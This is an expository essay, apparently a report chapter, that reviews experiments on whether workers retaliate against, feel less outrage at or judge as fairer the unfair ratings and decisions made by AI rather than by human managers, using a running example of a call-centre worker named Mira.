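In the trust game, a small drop in what people return can remove much of the profit from being kind. Trustors in Dvorak's study gave up 2 units and got back an average of 2.55 when they made the decision themselves and 2.35 when ChatGPT made it for them. The return was only 8 percent lower, but the profit after subtracting the 2 units fell by more than a third, from 0.55 to 0.35.

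Dvorak and colleagues do not attribute this to reciprocity, because their overall index of reciprocity was nearly the same for human and AI partners. Participants instead said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person. Whatever the motive, the effect is much the same for anyone who hopes to profit from treating people well.

Goodwill can be added to the condition for when unfairness stops paying. Treating someone fairly is the better choice for a decider who cares only about money if

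*p* × *L* + *r* > *g*

where *p* × *L* is the expected loss from punishment, *g* is the gain from being unfair, and *r* is the value of the goodwill that fair treatment earns. Suppose unfairness would gain an operator $4 per worker and cost it $3 in expected retaliation. If fair treatment also earns $1.50 in goodwill, fairness wins by 50 cents. If goodwill shrinks by as much as the profit in the trust game did, it is worth about 95 cents, and unfairness wins by 5 cents. Workers in this example retaliate against the AI exactly as much as they would against a person, and the operator still has a reason to treat them worse.

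So even if people keep refusing unfair offers from an AI, as most of the ultimatum experiments suggest, the check can still weaken if they reward fair treatment less. Mira might work an extra Saturday for a manager who gave her the four she deserved, because she feels he did right by her. If software gives her the same four, she may just accept it as correct.

An operator could keep some of the goodwill by not disclosing that an AI is deciding. When Dvorak's participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT often. Another 647 people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In four of the five games, they did no better than chance unless they also saw ChatGPT's written reasons. Players delegated 38 percent of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other side would know, and 41 percent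 when it would not.

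## Do workers hold back effort when an AI rates or pays them badly?

Workers can rarely reject a rating the way a responder rejects an offer, but they can work less, as the underpaid cataloguers in Germany did. If Mira handles fewer calls after the software gives her a two, it matters to the company whether she is retaliating or discouraged. The company loses work to retaliation when ratings are unfair, and to discouragement when they are inaccurate. It could therefore avoid discouragement with software that scores low but consistently, so that better calls still score higher.

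### A factory in Minecraft

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* reports the experiment closest to Mira's situation. It took place in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up raw materials and turn them into tools. Researchers recruited 382 players as workers. Each had ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe, which takes several steps, and repeated the task three times. Before starting, workers rated their own skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced. After each round, a manager rated them on the same scale. Workers received a fixed fee of $7.80, plus a bonus of 20 cents for an intermediate rating or 50 cents for an advanced one. A beginner rating earned no bonus.

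The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager:

- *A human*, who was another participant and had finished the training quickly.
- *A human advised by AI*, who saw a recommendation before giving each rating. Workers knew only that their manager was human.
- *A rule-based AI*, which rated workers by how fast they progressed towards the pickaxe.
- *A decision-tree AI*, which sorted cases through a series of simple tests. The researchers had trained it on ratings that experienced crowdworkers gave to recorded games.

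Workers under either AI saw a robot figure and a label telling them that their manager was an AI program.

| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| *Workers' own ratings* | 8% | 61% | 31% | *(would have paid 28 cents)* |

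The rule-based AI paid 40 percent less than the human managers, yet its workers considered their ratings just as fair on average. Under human managers, workers felt much less fairly treated when their rating was lower than their self-rating than when the two matched. That difference was less than half as large under the rule-based AI. There was also no reliable drop in motivation.

The decision-tree AI paid workers 60 percent less than the human managers did, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell. Workers evidently don't accept whatever an AI pays them. Both systems had the same label, so the difference must come from how they rated people.

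Workers reacted to disappointing ratings in much the same way whether or not their human manager had AI advice. The researchers take this as a sign that people react more strongly to a person's judgment than to a machine's. But the advice only partly changed the ratings, and pay did not differ reliably between these two groups. A cleaner test would give workers identical ratings and vary only what they are told about who made them.

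### Was it "silent exploitation"?

The researchers' phrase fits only if the workers got less than a fair return, and the experiment doesn't establish what a fair return would have been. Human managers rated 46 percent of performances as advanced, but only 31 percent of workers considered themselves advanced. The experimenters paid the bonuses, so generous ratings cost the managers nothing. The rule-based AI may have underpaid good players, or the human managers may have overpaid average ones.

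The workers under the rule-based AI may also have had little to protest about. They didn't know what human managers were paying. Most of them probably considered themselves intermediate, and the AI nearly always gave them that rating. Only 11 percent of its ratings paid nothing, about half the share among human managers. Its average pay was low because it almost never rated anyone as advanced. The researchers found no reliable evidence that it rated workers below their own assessment more often than human managers did, but it was less likely to rate them above it. Much of the pay cut may therefore have come from workers missing out on higher ratings than they gave themselves, which they could easily have failed to notice.

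Disappointing ratings may have mattered less under the rule-based AI partly because the disappointments were smaller, which could account for some of the apparent leniency towards a machine. Most of its disappointed workers had called themselves advanced and were paid as intermediate, so they still got 20 cents. Disappointed workers with human managers were more likely to get nothing. The decision-tree AI also often paid nothing, and disappointing ratings made about as much difference there as under human managers.

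The evidence that the rule-based AI did not reduce motivation is weak. The estimated change compared with human managers was −0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. That interval includes the decision-tree AI's estimate of −0.14, so the rule-based AI may have reduced motivation just as much. The evidence on fairness is stronger. The estimated change was close to zero, and the interval, from −0.33 to 0.33, excludes the drop of 0.41 under the decision-tree AI.

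Even the drop in motivation under the decision-tree AI may have had little to do with unfairness. A one-point rise in felt fairness went with a rise in motivation in the next round of 0.15 under human managers, but only about 0.04 under the decision-tree AI. If these estimates are on the same scale, a drop of 0.41 in fairness would account for between 0.02 and 0.06 of the 0.14 drop in motivation. Discouragement could explain the rest, since nearly half of this AI's ratings came with no pay.

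"Motivation" here means workers' answers to four questions about enjoyment, effort, pressure and freedom of choice. The game server tracked workers' movements, mining and time taken, but the published results don't compare how much they produced under each manager. The researchers also didn't ask about anger or any other feeling towards the manager. Their summary attributes the results to a "muted emotional response", but they inferred this from the fairness ratings. However, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five studies by Jago and others in which people reported more negative emotions under algorithmic managers than under human ones.

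The informal check's most important limitation is that these workers had no way to punish anyone. Human managers earned 50 cents a round whatever their workers did, so a worker who slacked off would have risked only her own bonus. Workers also couldn't complain or organise, because the researchers had turned off communication with managers and workers could not contact each other. The experiment can suggest that people resent some low ratings less when an AI gives them, but it can't show whether people would retaliate less.

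### A fixed rule or a boss's discretion

People also seem to react less strongly to a machine than to a person when it decides who loses a job. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment, published by Brice Corgnet in 2023, in which a human boss or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. Workers generally reacted more negatively when a person made the decision, although this varied between tasks.

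But the algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while human bosses could choose freely. In one task, for example, a boss could ignore output and reward the effort of a worker who had a handicap. Workers dismissed by the algorithm knew why, but those dismissed by a boss could suspect favouritism or malice. The experiment therefore compares a known rule with a person's discretion, and people might react just as mildly to a boss who had to follow the same rule.

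The workers who kept their jobs tended to perform better when a human boss had chosen them, though in most tasks the difference could have been due to chance. *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, that positive feedback from an AI manager motivated people less than the same feedback from a person. An operator may therefore avoid some anger by having an algorithm deliver bad news, but lose some goodwill if it also delivers good news.

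Strobel's own experiment separates rules from discretion more directly. It put 508 people online into pairs of one worker and one manager. The worker started with 120 cents and could give up any part of it as "effort", and the manager received twice what the worker gave up. If the worker's effort reached a threshold, the experimenter paid the worker a 120-cent bonus. In the ordinary process, the manager set the threshold after seeing the worker's effort. In the automated process, the manager set it beforehand and could not change it.

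Workers gave about 11 cents less under the automated process, which cost their managers 22 cents, so it could have been retaliation. Strobel tested this by letting managers choose the process in half the pairs and assigning it at random in the other half. Workers who wanted to punish a manager for automating should have given less when the manager chose automation than when it was assigned at random. They gave only about 1 cent less, which could easily be due to chance. They also considered the two processes about equally fair.

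On average, workers expected the automated process to set a threshold about 11 cents lower, and they cut their effort by almost exactly that amount. But managers set similar thresholds in both processes. Most of the drop therefore looks like an attempt to earn the bonus with as little effort as possible. However, Strobel asked about expectations only after workers had chosen their effort, so some may have adjusted their answers to match their choice.

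A person set the threshold in both processes in this experiment, and no AI made any decisions. People may respond this way to rigid rules whether or not a computer applies them. If Mira worked less because she expected the software to apply a lower standard, the company could correct her mistake by telling her the standard, without treating her any better.

### A minimum that a person or an algorithm imposes

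In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025), workers could reduce their managers' earnings only by reducing their own. The experiment had 244 worker-manager pairs, mostly students in Vienna. In each 90-second round, workers used a mouse to move up to 50 sliders to the exact middle of a line. The worker and the manager each earned 6 cents for every slider placed correctly, so a worker who left ten sliders undone out of resentment would have cost them 60 cents each.

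Each pair played five rounds. Before each round, either the manager or an algorithm acting for the manager decided whether to impose a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. A worker who missed the minimum earned nothing, but the manager still got paid for every correct slider. Participants were told only that an algorithm would decide, but the algorithm was really a coin flip.

Workers placed about 2.4 more sliders when a human manager imposed a minimum than when the manager didn't. When the algorithm decided whether to impose one, the minimum made almost no difference. Comparing all four groups suggests that this isn't because people try harder for a human boss.

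| | A person decides | An algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | *baseline* | +2.1 sliders |
| Minimum | +2.4 sliders | +2.3 sliders |

Workers who faced a minimum did equally well whether a human manager or an algorithm had imposed it. Those whom human managers had left free produced the least. Positive reciprocity predicts the opposite, because a manager who imposes no minimum shows trust, which workers should repay. The result is uncertain, because the difference between the effects of human and algorithmic control narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Human managers also chose when to impose a minimum, so the workers they left free may have differed from the others.

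Neither human nor algorithmic control led workers to hold back effort, but control may have damaged their trust in the manager. After the last round, the pairs played a trust game in which the worker could send some of her money to the manager. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything. The paper's abstract links this to human control, but Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found no reliable difference between human and algorithmic control. If the effect is real, a manager can lose a worker's trust over a decision he didn't make. The evidence is thin, though, because only 23 of the 240 workers in this analysis sent nothing.

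The experiment is also a reason to distrust self-reported motivation. Workers with human managers said they were less motivated with a minimum than without one (3.4 vs. 4.0 out of 5), yet they produced more. Workers managed by the algorithm reported the same motivation with or without a minimum. If the researchers had asked only about motivation, they would have concluded that human control reduced effort. The Minecraft results could mislead in either direction for the same reason.

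### Slacking before the rating arrives

Some people put in less effort as soon as they learn that an AI will judge them. Abel and colleagues asked 1,491 American volunteers to write messages encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some that a group of people would rate the messages and told others that an AI would. Some volunteers could earn up to a dollar for a good rating, plus $10 if their message was among the best 20.

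The effect depended on how much volunteers cared about the cause. Those who gave food shortages a lower priority spent 11 to 14 percent less time writing for an AI judge, or about 40 seconds less, while those who gave them a higher priority spent about as long for either judge. Time is an imperfect measure of effort, since an extra minute of writing did little to improve a message.

The volunteers' lower effort can't be retaliation for a bad rating, because they had not received one. Abel and colleagues think the volunteers held back mainly because they doubted the AI's competence. The volunteers rated the AI about one point out of ten worse than human judges at finding the most effective messages. They also considered the AI less fair, but this explained less of the drop in effort.

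But doubts about competence explain only part of the effect. Among the less committed volunteers who received no performance pay, allowing for these doubts shrinks the estimated drop from 41 seconds to 31. Even that reduction may overstate how much the doubts caused people to write less, because people who had made little effort may have been readier to criticize the judge.

The drop was about as large among unpaid volunteers as among those paid for performance, which also suggests that more than money was involved. An unreliable judge gives a paid writer less reason to try, because a better message may not earn more, but this doesn't apply to unpaid writers. Unpaid volunteers could still have cared about their message being chosen for the campaign, so an unreliable judge may have discouraged them in a different way.

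To reassure some volunteers, the economists told them that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable a message was. These volunteers believed the AI would value those qualities, but they didn't think it was any better at its job, and they didn't work harder.

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) ruled out the possibility that workers expect an easier standard from an AI, the explanation that fits Strobel's results. The researchers paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures and told each one whether a person or ChatGPT would judge the captions. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture among captions with the same kind of judge. Since the share of winners was fixed, it didn't matter whether workers expected ChatGPT to be lenient.

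Participants writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions than those writing for a person (251 characters versus 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds versus 94). They also pasted text into more of their captions (20 percent versus 10 percent), which suggests that more of them used outside tools. The difference in time disappears when the economists compare pasted and unpasted captions separately. Both human graders and ChatGPT rated the captions written for ChatGPT somewhat lower than captions of equal length written for a person.

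These workers seem to have taken less care, but it isn't clear that this would hurt an employer. Without the adjustment for length, human graders gave slightly higher marks to the captions written for ChatGPT to grade. Human grading cost $6,480, while ChatGPT's cost $11.67 plus a day of programming. A small loss of quality would do little to deter an employer who could save that much.

*Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) compared AI and human management among 504 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and found no significant differences in performance, motivation, felt fairness or commitment. Yet people surveyed in the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, according to *AI and jobs*. People may dislike the idea of an AI boss more than the experience of having one. But the study compared AI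 with human managers, not fair with unfair treatment, so it provides little evidence of how people would respond to an AI that cheated them.

### Telling retaliation from discouragement

None of these experiments clearly shows workers retaliating against an AI by holding back effort.

| Study | What workers did | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft experiment | Reported lower motivation under the harsher AI only | Discouragement, or resentment with no outlet |
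| Corgnet | Reacted less negatively to dismissal by an algorithm | Weaker retaliation, or acceptance of a known rule |
| Strobel | Gave less under an automated process | Expecting a lower standard |
| Dorner and Fellner-Röhling | Didn't hold back under either kind of control | No retaliation through effort |
| Abel and colleagues | Wrote for less time if less committed | Partly discouragement, partly unexplained |
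| Almog and colleagues | Pasted more text and took less care | Less desire to impress an AI |
| Dong and colleagues | Worked equally well | No reaction |

Most of these studies weren't designed to test for retaliation, and in several the workers weren't treated unfairly. If people work less carefully simply because an AI is judging them, the effect is like the machine penalty and gives the operator no reason to make its AI fairer.

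To detect retaliation, an experiment would have to vary both the fairness of the rating and its source, which requires four groups. Suppose workers complete 100 tasks after a fair rating from a person and 80 after an unfair one. With an AI, they complete 95 after a fair rating and 85 after an unfair one. Unfairness then reduces output by 20 tasks for the human manager and 10 for the AI's operator, so the deterrent is half as strong with the AI. Comparing only the two groups that received unfair ratings would show a difference of 5 tasks but not how much unfairness reduced output in each case.

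*The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023) is a research plan registered before its data were collected. In the study, workers learn that either an algorithm or a member of the personnel team has assigned them to a task. Some get the better-paid task they wanted, and others get a worse one. The researchers then count the workers' errors and ask what wage they would want for working under the same manager again. A higher wage demand can reveal a grudge that doesn't show up in the work.

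Even with all four groups, a drop in effort could be discouragement. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to add a second task whose pay doesn't depend on any rating, and tell half the workers that their work on it earns money for the operator and the other half that it earns money for nobody. Workers who have lost confidence in their abilities should slack off equally in both cases, while those who want to punish the operator should slack off mainly when it would lose the operator money. The experimenter would also have to check that workers don't simply find useless work boring, for example by including workers who were rated fairly.

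Abel and colleagues came closest to such a test a week after their first experiment. They told volunteers whether their messages had scored above or below the median, then asked them to write a campaign slogan for no extra pay. Among volunteers who had never been offered performance pay, those who got a below-median score from an AI spent about 13 seconds less (roughly 20 percent) on the slogan than those who got one from people. After above-median scores, there was no significant difference.

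People here reacted more strongly to bad news from an AI, which is the opposite of what the Minecraft and dismissal experiments suggest. The result is of borderline statistical significance, and nobody had manipulated the ratings to make them unfair. The slogans were for the charity, so volunteers who wrote less may have been punishing the charity for using AI, or lost interest in helping an organisation whose judge they didn't respect. A version in which the slogans helped nobody could have distinguished between these explanations.

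## Does the same bad decision seem fairer or less fair when an AI makes it?

If Mira thinks software rates calls more fairly than managers do, she has less reason to hit back over her two than if her manager had given it, and more reason if she thinks software is less fair. Psychologists have found evidence for both reactions, mostly from vignette studies, in which people read a short description of a decision and say how they feel about it. Researchers can easily change the decision-maker and nothing else in these descriptions, but people may not respond to a real loss the way they respond to an imaginary one.

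### Bad news from an impartial source

In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) ran six experiments with 2,794 people and found that bad decisions seemed fairer when an AI made them. In the first, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being interns in a dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Either a personnel manager with ten years of experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. The students then rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was on a scale from 1 to 7.

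Students who lost the dispute rated the AI 0.72 points higher than the manager. Students who won rated it 0.23 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Losing therefore reduced the AI's rating less than the manager's, by 0.89 points compared with 1.84. The same was true when 421 American adults imagined a similar dispute over a bonus, with losing reducing the AI's rating by 1.51 points and the manager's by 2.35. Both groups based their ratings mainly on whether they had won.

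In two more experiments, participants imagined causing a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. Either an AI or a manager at their company then let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. Only those who were dismissed thought the AI was fairer than the manager. People who thought the decision-maker was fairer were also more willing to accept the decision and felt more committed to the company.

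Only one of the six experiments measured behaviour. In it, 218 students tried to click on dots as they appeared on a screen, and either an AI or a research assistant supposedly assessed their practice round. Every student was told that their practice was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more rounds. The students thought the AI was fairer, apparently because it seemed unemotional, and those who considered their assessor fairer scored higher in the final round.

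This is weak evidence that people work harder after a bad verdict from an AI. Choi and Chao report that students saw the AI as fairer and that those who perceived more fairness scored higher, but not whether students assessed by the AI scored higher overall. The students also rated fairness after the final round, so those who had just done well may have rated their assessor as fairer for that reason.

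The AI's advantage was smaller in the last experiment, where 1,092 people from many countries imagined missing out on a bonus. This time, the manager and the AI used the same company manuals. One of the two groups judging the AI also read a reminder that AI systems learn from past decisions and can copy managers' biases. The published estimates compare each group with the average of all three. They imply that people rated the AI fairer than the manager by about 0.29 points without the reminder and about 0.16 points with it. The group that read the reminder didn't differ reliably from either of the others, so the reminder may have weakened the AI's advantage without removing it.

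In a later summary for managers, Chao and Choi go further, writing that the reminder made people react the same way to AI and human decisions, and that people are far less inclined to appeal against an AI's decision. But their experiments measured how acceptable people found a decision and never gave anyone the chance to appeal.

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

Participants in those experiments couldn't tell whether the decision against them was wrong. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues studied a clearly wrong decision in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In one of their eight studies, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the screener of its job applications systematically rated women lower. The screener was either a personnel specialist or a self-learning algorithm.

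Participants' outrage averaged 73 on a scale from 0 to 100 when the specialist had discriminated and 61 when the algorithm had. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). In five further studies, it ranged from 0.26 standard deviations in a broad British sample to 0.80 in a small study of racial discrimination. Bigman and his colleagues use the term "algorithmic outrage deficit" for the weaker moral anger people feel when an algorithm commits the same wrong.

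The likely reason is that people see less prejudice behind an algorithm's ratings. In the study of 770 Americans, this perception statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. A stronger test varied what participants knew about the algorithm's makers. When they read that a firm known for its hostility to women had built the algorithm, their outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human culprit (5.85). The average was 5.52 when they knew nothing about the programmers, and 4.96 when the programmers came from a firm run by women that treated both sexes equally. So Mira might be as angry at the software as at a manager if she learned that the company had ordered a harsh version.

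Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to cause the deficit. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, the deficit was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

Anger at a company threatens it more than anger at its software does, so Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were by a company's hiring practices. They asked once when people learned who or what had screened the applications, and again when people learned of the discrimination.

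| Who screens applications | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personnel specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
| An algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |

Discrimination by an algorithm added less outrage than discrimination by a human screener, but people already disliked the company for using an algorithm. They ended up at least as angry at that company as at the one with the human screener. Their first answer may have influenced their second, since people who had just complained about the algorithm might have wanted to sound consistent. Still, the result gives a company little reason to expect an algorithm to protect its reputation.

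Other measures of blame also gave mixed results. When people compared two discriminating companies, they judged the one whose algorithm had discriminated slightly less harshly (54 versus 60 out of 100). They also gave a company less credit for treating women well if an algorithm was responsible (42 versus 51), which fits the weaker goodwill towards AI in the trust game. But the Norwegian workers were about equally likely to want an apology, an internal audit and more hiring of women whether a person or an algorithm had discriminated.

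The largest difference in how people treated the company appeared in a study of 225 men in the United States and Canada, who judged a lawsuit by rejected applicants. On average, they rated their agreement that the company was liable at 67 out of 100 when a person had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. However, they had read that the law required proof of intentional prejudice. Someone who doubts that an algorithm can be prejudiced could reasonably find no liability under that rule, and might still hold the company responsible for carelessness.

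All eight studies recorded what onlookers said, not what victims did. This may matter because, in the British sample, men's outrage at discrimination against women fell more clearly than women's did when an algorithm was to blame. Onlookers also seldom pay to punish even a human wrongdoer, so a drop in their anger may reduce the threat of punishment less than a drop in victims' anger would.

### Reduced to a number

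Other studies find that people consider algorithms less fair. Newman, Fast and Harmon, in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), trace this to algorithmic reductionism, the belief that an algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers and evaluates those numbers out of context. Mira might remember a long call in which she calmed a bereaved customer, and suspect that the software counted only how long it lasted.

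Three of their experiments asked people to rate the fairness of a procedure from 1 to 7:

| Decision | Who rated it | A person decides | An algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions or layoffs | 199 online participants | 4.92 | 4.21 |
| New policy on pay, promotions and layoffs | 1,654 university employees | 3.52 | 3.35 |
| Performance reviews | 197 students | 4.35 | 3.87 |

The differences were 0.50, 0.11 and 0.39 standard deviations. In the first experiment, participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than managers did, about 7.5 compared with 6. But they thought it gave less weight to qualities like leadership skills and attitude towards clients, and this belief helped explain why it seemed less fair.

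The university employees had the most at stake, because they knew that their employer was planning to change its personnel practices. The researchers told some of them that the new policy would consider numbers such as hours worked, and others that it would consider qualities such as potential for growth. Using numbers reduced perceived fairness by 0.18 standard deviations, somewhat more than using an algorithm did. So part of the objection seems to be to the use of numbers, which a human team can also rely on. But employees still saw an algorithm that considered personal qualities as less fair than a team that considered the same qualities.

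The students expected the algorithm to miss the context even when they read that it would also assess videos in which employees explained their achievements and difficulties.

The gap is wider among people who imagine applying for a job. In *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues asked 249 people to rate the fairness of a company's screening process from 0 to 10. They gave it an average of 7.95 if the hiring manager screened the applications, 3.79 if an algorithm did it alone and 4.97 if the manager had an algorithm's help. In a second study, another 272 people learned whether they had made the shortlist before they found out who or what had decided. Both those who made it and those who didn't thought the process less fair when the algorithm had decided. People shortlisted by the algorithm rated the process about as fair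 as people rejected by a manager did.

More than a third of the people recruited for each study failed the attention checks, but the results were similar when they were included. Lavanchy and colleagues suggest that applicants expect an algorithm to overlook what makes them unusual, which is close to what Newman and his colleagues found among employees.

### Anger where a boss would cause shame

People can see a decision as unfair without being angry about it. *Shame or Anger?* (2026) measured anger directly. In its first study, 265 full-time employees in China read about a worker named Chen Yu, who gets negative feedback from either a team leader or an AI evaluation system. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that he would feel various emotions.

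Participants expected more anger after the AI's feedback (2.25 vs. 2.05) and more shame after the leader's (3.57 vs. 2.88). The difference in shame was more than three times as large. The paper reports a large effect of 0.76 standard deviations for anger, but its averages imply only about 0.27. The average anger rating was below the middle of the scale even after the AI's feedback, so most participants probably didn't expect Chen Yu to be very angry.

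Also, Chen Yu really did perform badly in the scenario, so the study measures how people expect someone to take deserved criticism, while Mira's rating of two is undeserved. Shame could still matter to the informal check, because someone who blames himself for a bad rating is unlikely to punish the person who gave it. If people feel less shame when software gives the rating, they may find it easier to blame someone else, even if they aren't much angrier.

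A second study surveyed 659 employees at nine companies. Those who reported more negative feedback from AI also reported more anger, and angrier employees said they did more to avoid demanding or stressful work. Such avoidance could hurt an employer, as retaliation would. But the survey can't show that the feedback caused the anger. The link between anger and avoidance was also so strong (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match) that the two sets of questions may partly have measured the same thing.

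### What may decide the direction

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Choi and Chao asked whether the decision-maker was fair, unbiased and impartial, and people expect a machine to be unbiased and impartial. Newman and Lavanchy asked whether the procedure was fair, which leaves room for complaints about missing information. In Leventhal's terms, an AI may do well on lack of bias and badly on accuracy. Mira could believe that the software isn't biased against her but doesn't understand her calls.

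AI decisions also seem to compare better with human ones when the news is bad than when it is good. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies by Yalcin and colleagues of consumers who learned, for example, whether a company had accepted their application. They reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a person, partly because they found it easier to take credit for a person's favourable decision. The difference was smaller for rejections. Choi and Chao found no reliable difference between AI and people when the news was good, but an advantage for AI when it was bad.

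Choi and Chao think the starting points differ because applicants hope to gain something new, while the employees in their own scenarios could lose what they already had. This can't explain everything, because Newman and colleagues found that the algorithm's disadvantage was about the same for layoffs as for promotions. And *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human* (Choung, Seberger and David, 2023) studied job applications, as Lavanchy did, but reached the opposite conclusion.

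The task may matter more. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis that concluded people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and that the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. Counting the calls Mira answered would probably meet both conditions, but judging how well she comforted a bereaved customer might meet neither. Marking essays seems to raise similar doubts. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* describes research in which students became less confident in their marks after learning that an AI had given them.

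People also compare the AI with the person who would otherwise make the decision. Choi and Chao describe earlier research in which people who expected discrimination preferred to have an algorithm evaluate them. The preference disappeared when they learned that algorithms are trained on past human judgments. A worker whose manager has favourites may therefore welcome the software that Mira resents, and may be slower to suspect that a low score from it is unfair.

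Finally, people may judge imagined decisions differently from real ones. Job applicants in Lavanchy's imaginary scenarios objected strongly to algorithms, while the university employees, who thought a new policy might affect them, objected only slightly. The Minecraft players, who received actual ratings and bonuses, considered one AI manager as fair as human managers and another less fair. There is also evidence from outside experiments. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* says that research widely links algorithmic management to feelings of unfairness, for example among gig workers under rigid systems. But these workers may be reacting to low pay or constant monitoring, which they might resent just as much if a person were in charge.

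### Seeming fair and being fair

People's fairness ratings don't show whether a decision was fair. In the dot-clicking experiment, every student failed the practice round however well they had done, yet the verdict seemed fairer when it supposedly came from an AI. Conversely, an algorithm that predicts performance better than any manager may seem unfair because it appears to reduce people to numbers.

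It is good that Mira isn't angry at the software if her calls deserved a two, but if they deserved a four, her calm means that nobody has a reason to check the score.

A company can profit when workers object less to software's ratings, whether or not the ratings are right. Suppose it gives 1,000 low ratings, each costing the worker a $200 bonus, and workers can't tell which ratings are wrong. They contest 30 percent of the ratings if managers give them and 20 percent if software does, so the software leads to 100 fewer disputes. If each dispute costs the company $30 to settle, it saves $3,000. If one rating in ten is wrong, it also keeps $2,000 it would have owed ten of those 100 workers. If one in five is wrong, it keeps $4,000, so the company gains more from workers' trust in the software when more of the low ratings are wrong.

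Bigman and his colleagues don't consider the outrage deficit irrational. Algorithms may discriminate less often than people do, and their biases are easier to correct. But someone has to notice a bias before it can be corrected, and anger is one of the things that make people look for bias.

People's milder reaction to an AI's decision might disappear once they have proof of a mistake. An influential 2015 paper, mentioned by MIT, found that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. But Bigman's participants knew from an outside audit that the algorithm had treated women worse, and they were still less outraged than when a person had done it.

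Chao and Choi conclude the main risk is "not rebellion, but resignation". They advise companies to look for hidden problems by tracking complaints, appeals and how many workers quit. But if workers assume the software is impartial, few may complain even when many of its ratings are wrong.

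## Who bears the cost when people hit back at an AI evaluator?

An unfair rating leads to fairer ones only if five things happen:

1. *Noticing*: Mira sees that the rating is unfair.
2. *Blame*: she holds someone responsible for it.
3. *Reaction*: she hits back, at some cost to herself.
4. *Loss*: the damage reaches someone who can change how the company rates calls.
5. *Change*: that person changes it.

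*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes a similar model by Baumert and others (2013). In that model, a person who witnesses a wrong has to recognize it as one, feel responsible and able to act, and decide that acting is worth it. The model doesn't cover what happens after the person acts, when the punishment can still fail because it falls on someone who has no say.

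All five steps have to succeed, so modest weaknesses compound. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 33 percent of the time. At 60 percent, it works about 8 percent of the time. Whether unfairness stops being worthwhile depends on the likelihood of punishment and the resulting loss. Punishment is more likely when people notice the unfairness, assign blame and react. The loss counts only if it falls on whoever makes the decision.

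| Step | The manager gave the two | Software gave the two |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Mira knows he skimmed three calls | She sees a score but not how the software reached it |
| Blame | He chose the rating | The software, its maker, the company or Mira herself |
| Reaction | She refuses the Saturday shift and loses $120 | She refuses the Saturday shift and loses $120 |
| Loss | He works Saturday himself or explains the gap to his boss | Mostly the shift supervisor and the callers |
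| Change | He can rate her fairly next month | Someone senior has to connect the empty shifts with the software and pay to fix it |

### Noticing a small share

People judge their own share only roughly, even when they can watch every allocation. In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023) paired 232 online workers to play Tetris, a video game in which players stack falling blocks. An allocator decided who controlled each block, and the screen showed the choice after every turn. Some pairs shared the turns equally, while in others one player got 90 percent of them. Players believed the allocator was either another worker or an AI, but it was always an algorithm.

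Players who had controlled 10 percent of the blocks estimated their share at 23.5 percent on average, and those who had controlled 90 percent estimated theirs at 70.2 percent. The players with few turns could hardly have guessed too low, because 10 percent was the lowest answer available. They still knew the distribution had gone badly for them, and rated its fairness at 2.81 out of 5, compared with 3.66 among players with equal turns. Whether they thought a person or an AI was responsible made no reliable difference to their ratings.

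Players who got nine turns in ten rated the distribution 3.84, so people who gain from an unfair allocation may be little help in spotting it. Mira also has less information than the Tetris players did, because she sees only her own score, while they saw who got every block.

### Letting someone else decide

Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) quotes a consulting firm that advertised temporary executives who could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders would start out "untainted". The paper tests whether people can shift blame this way.

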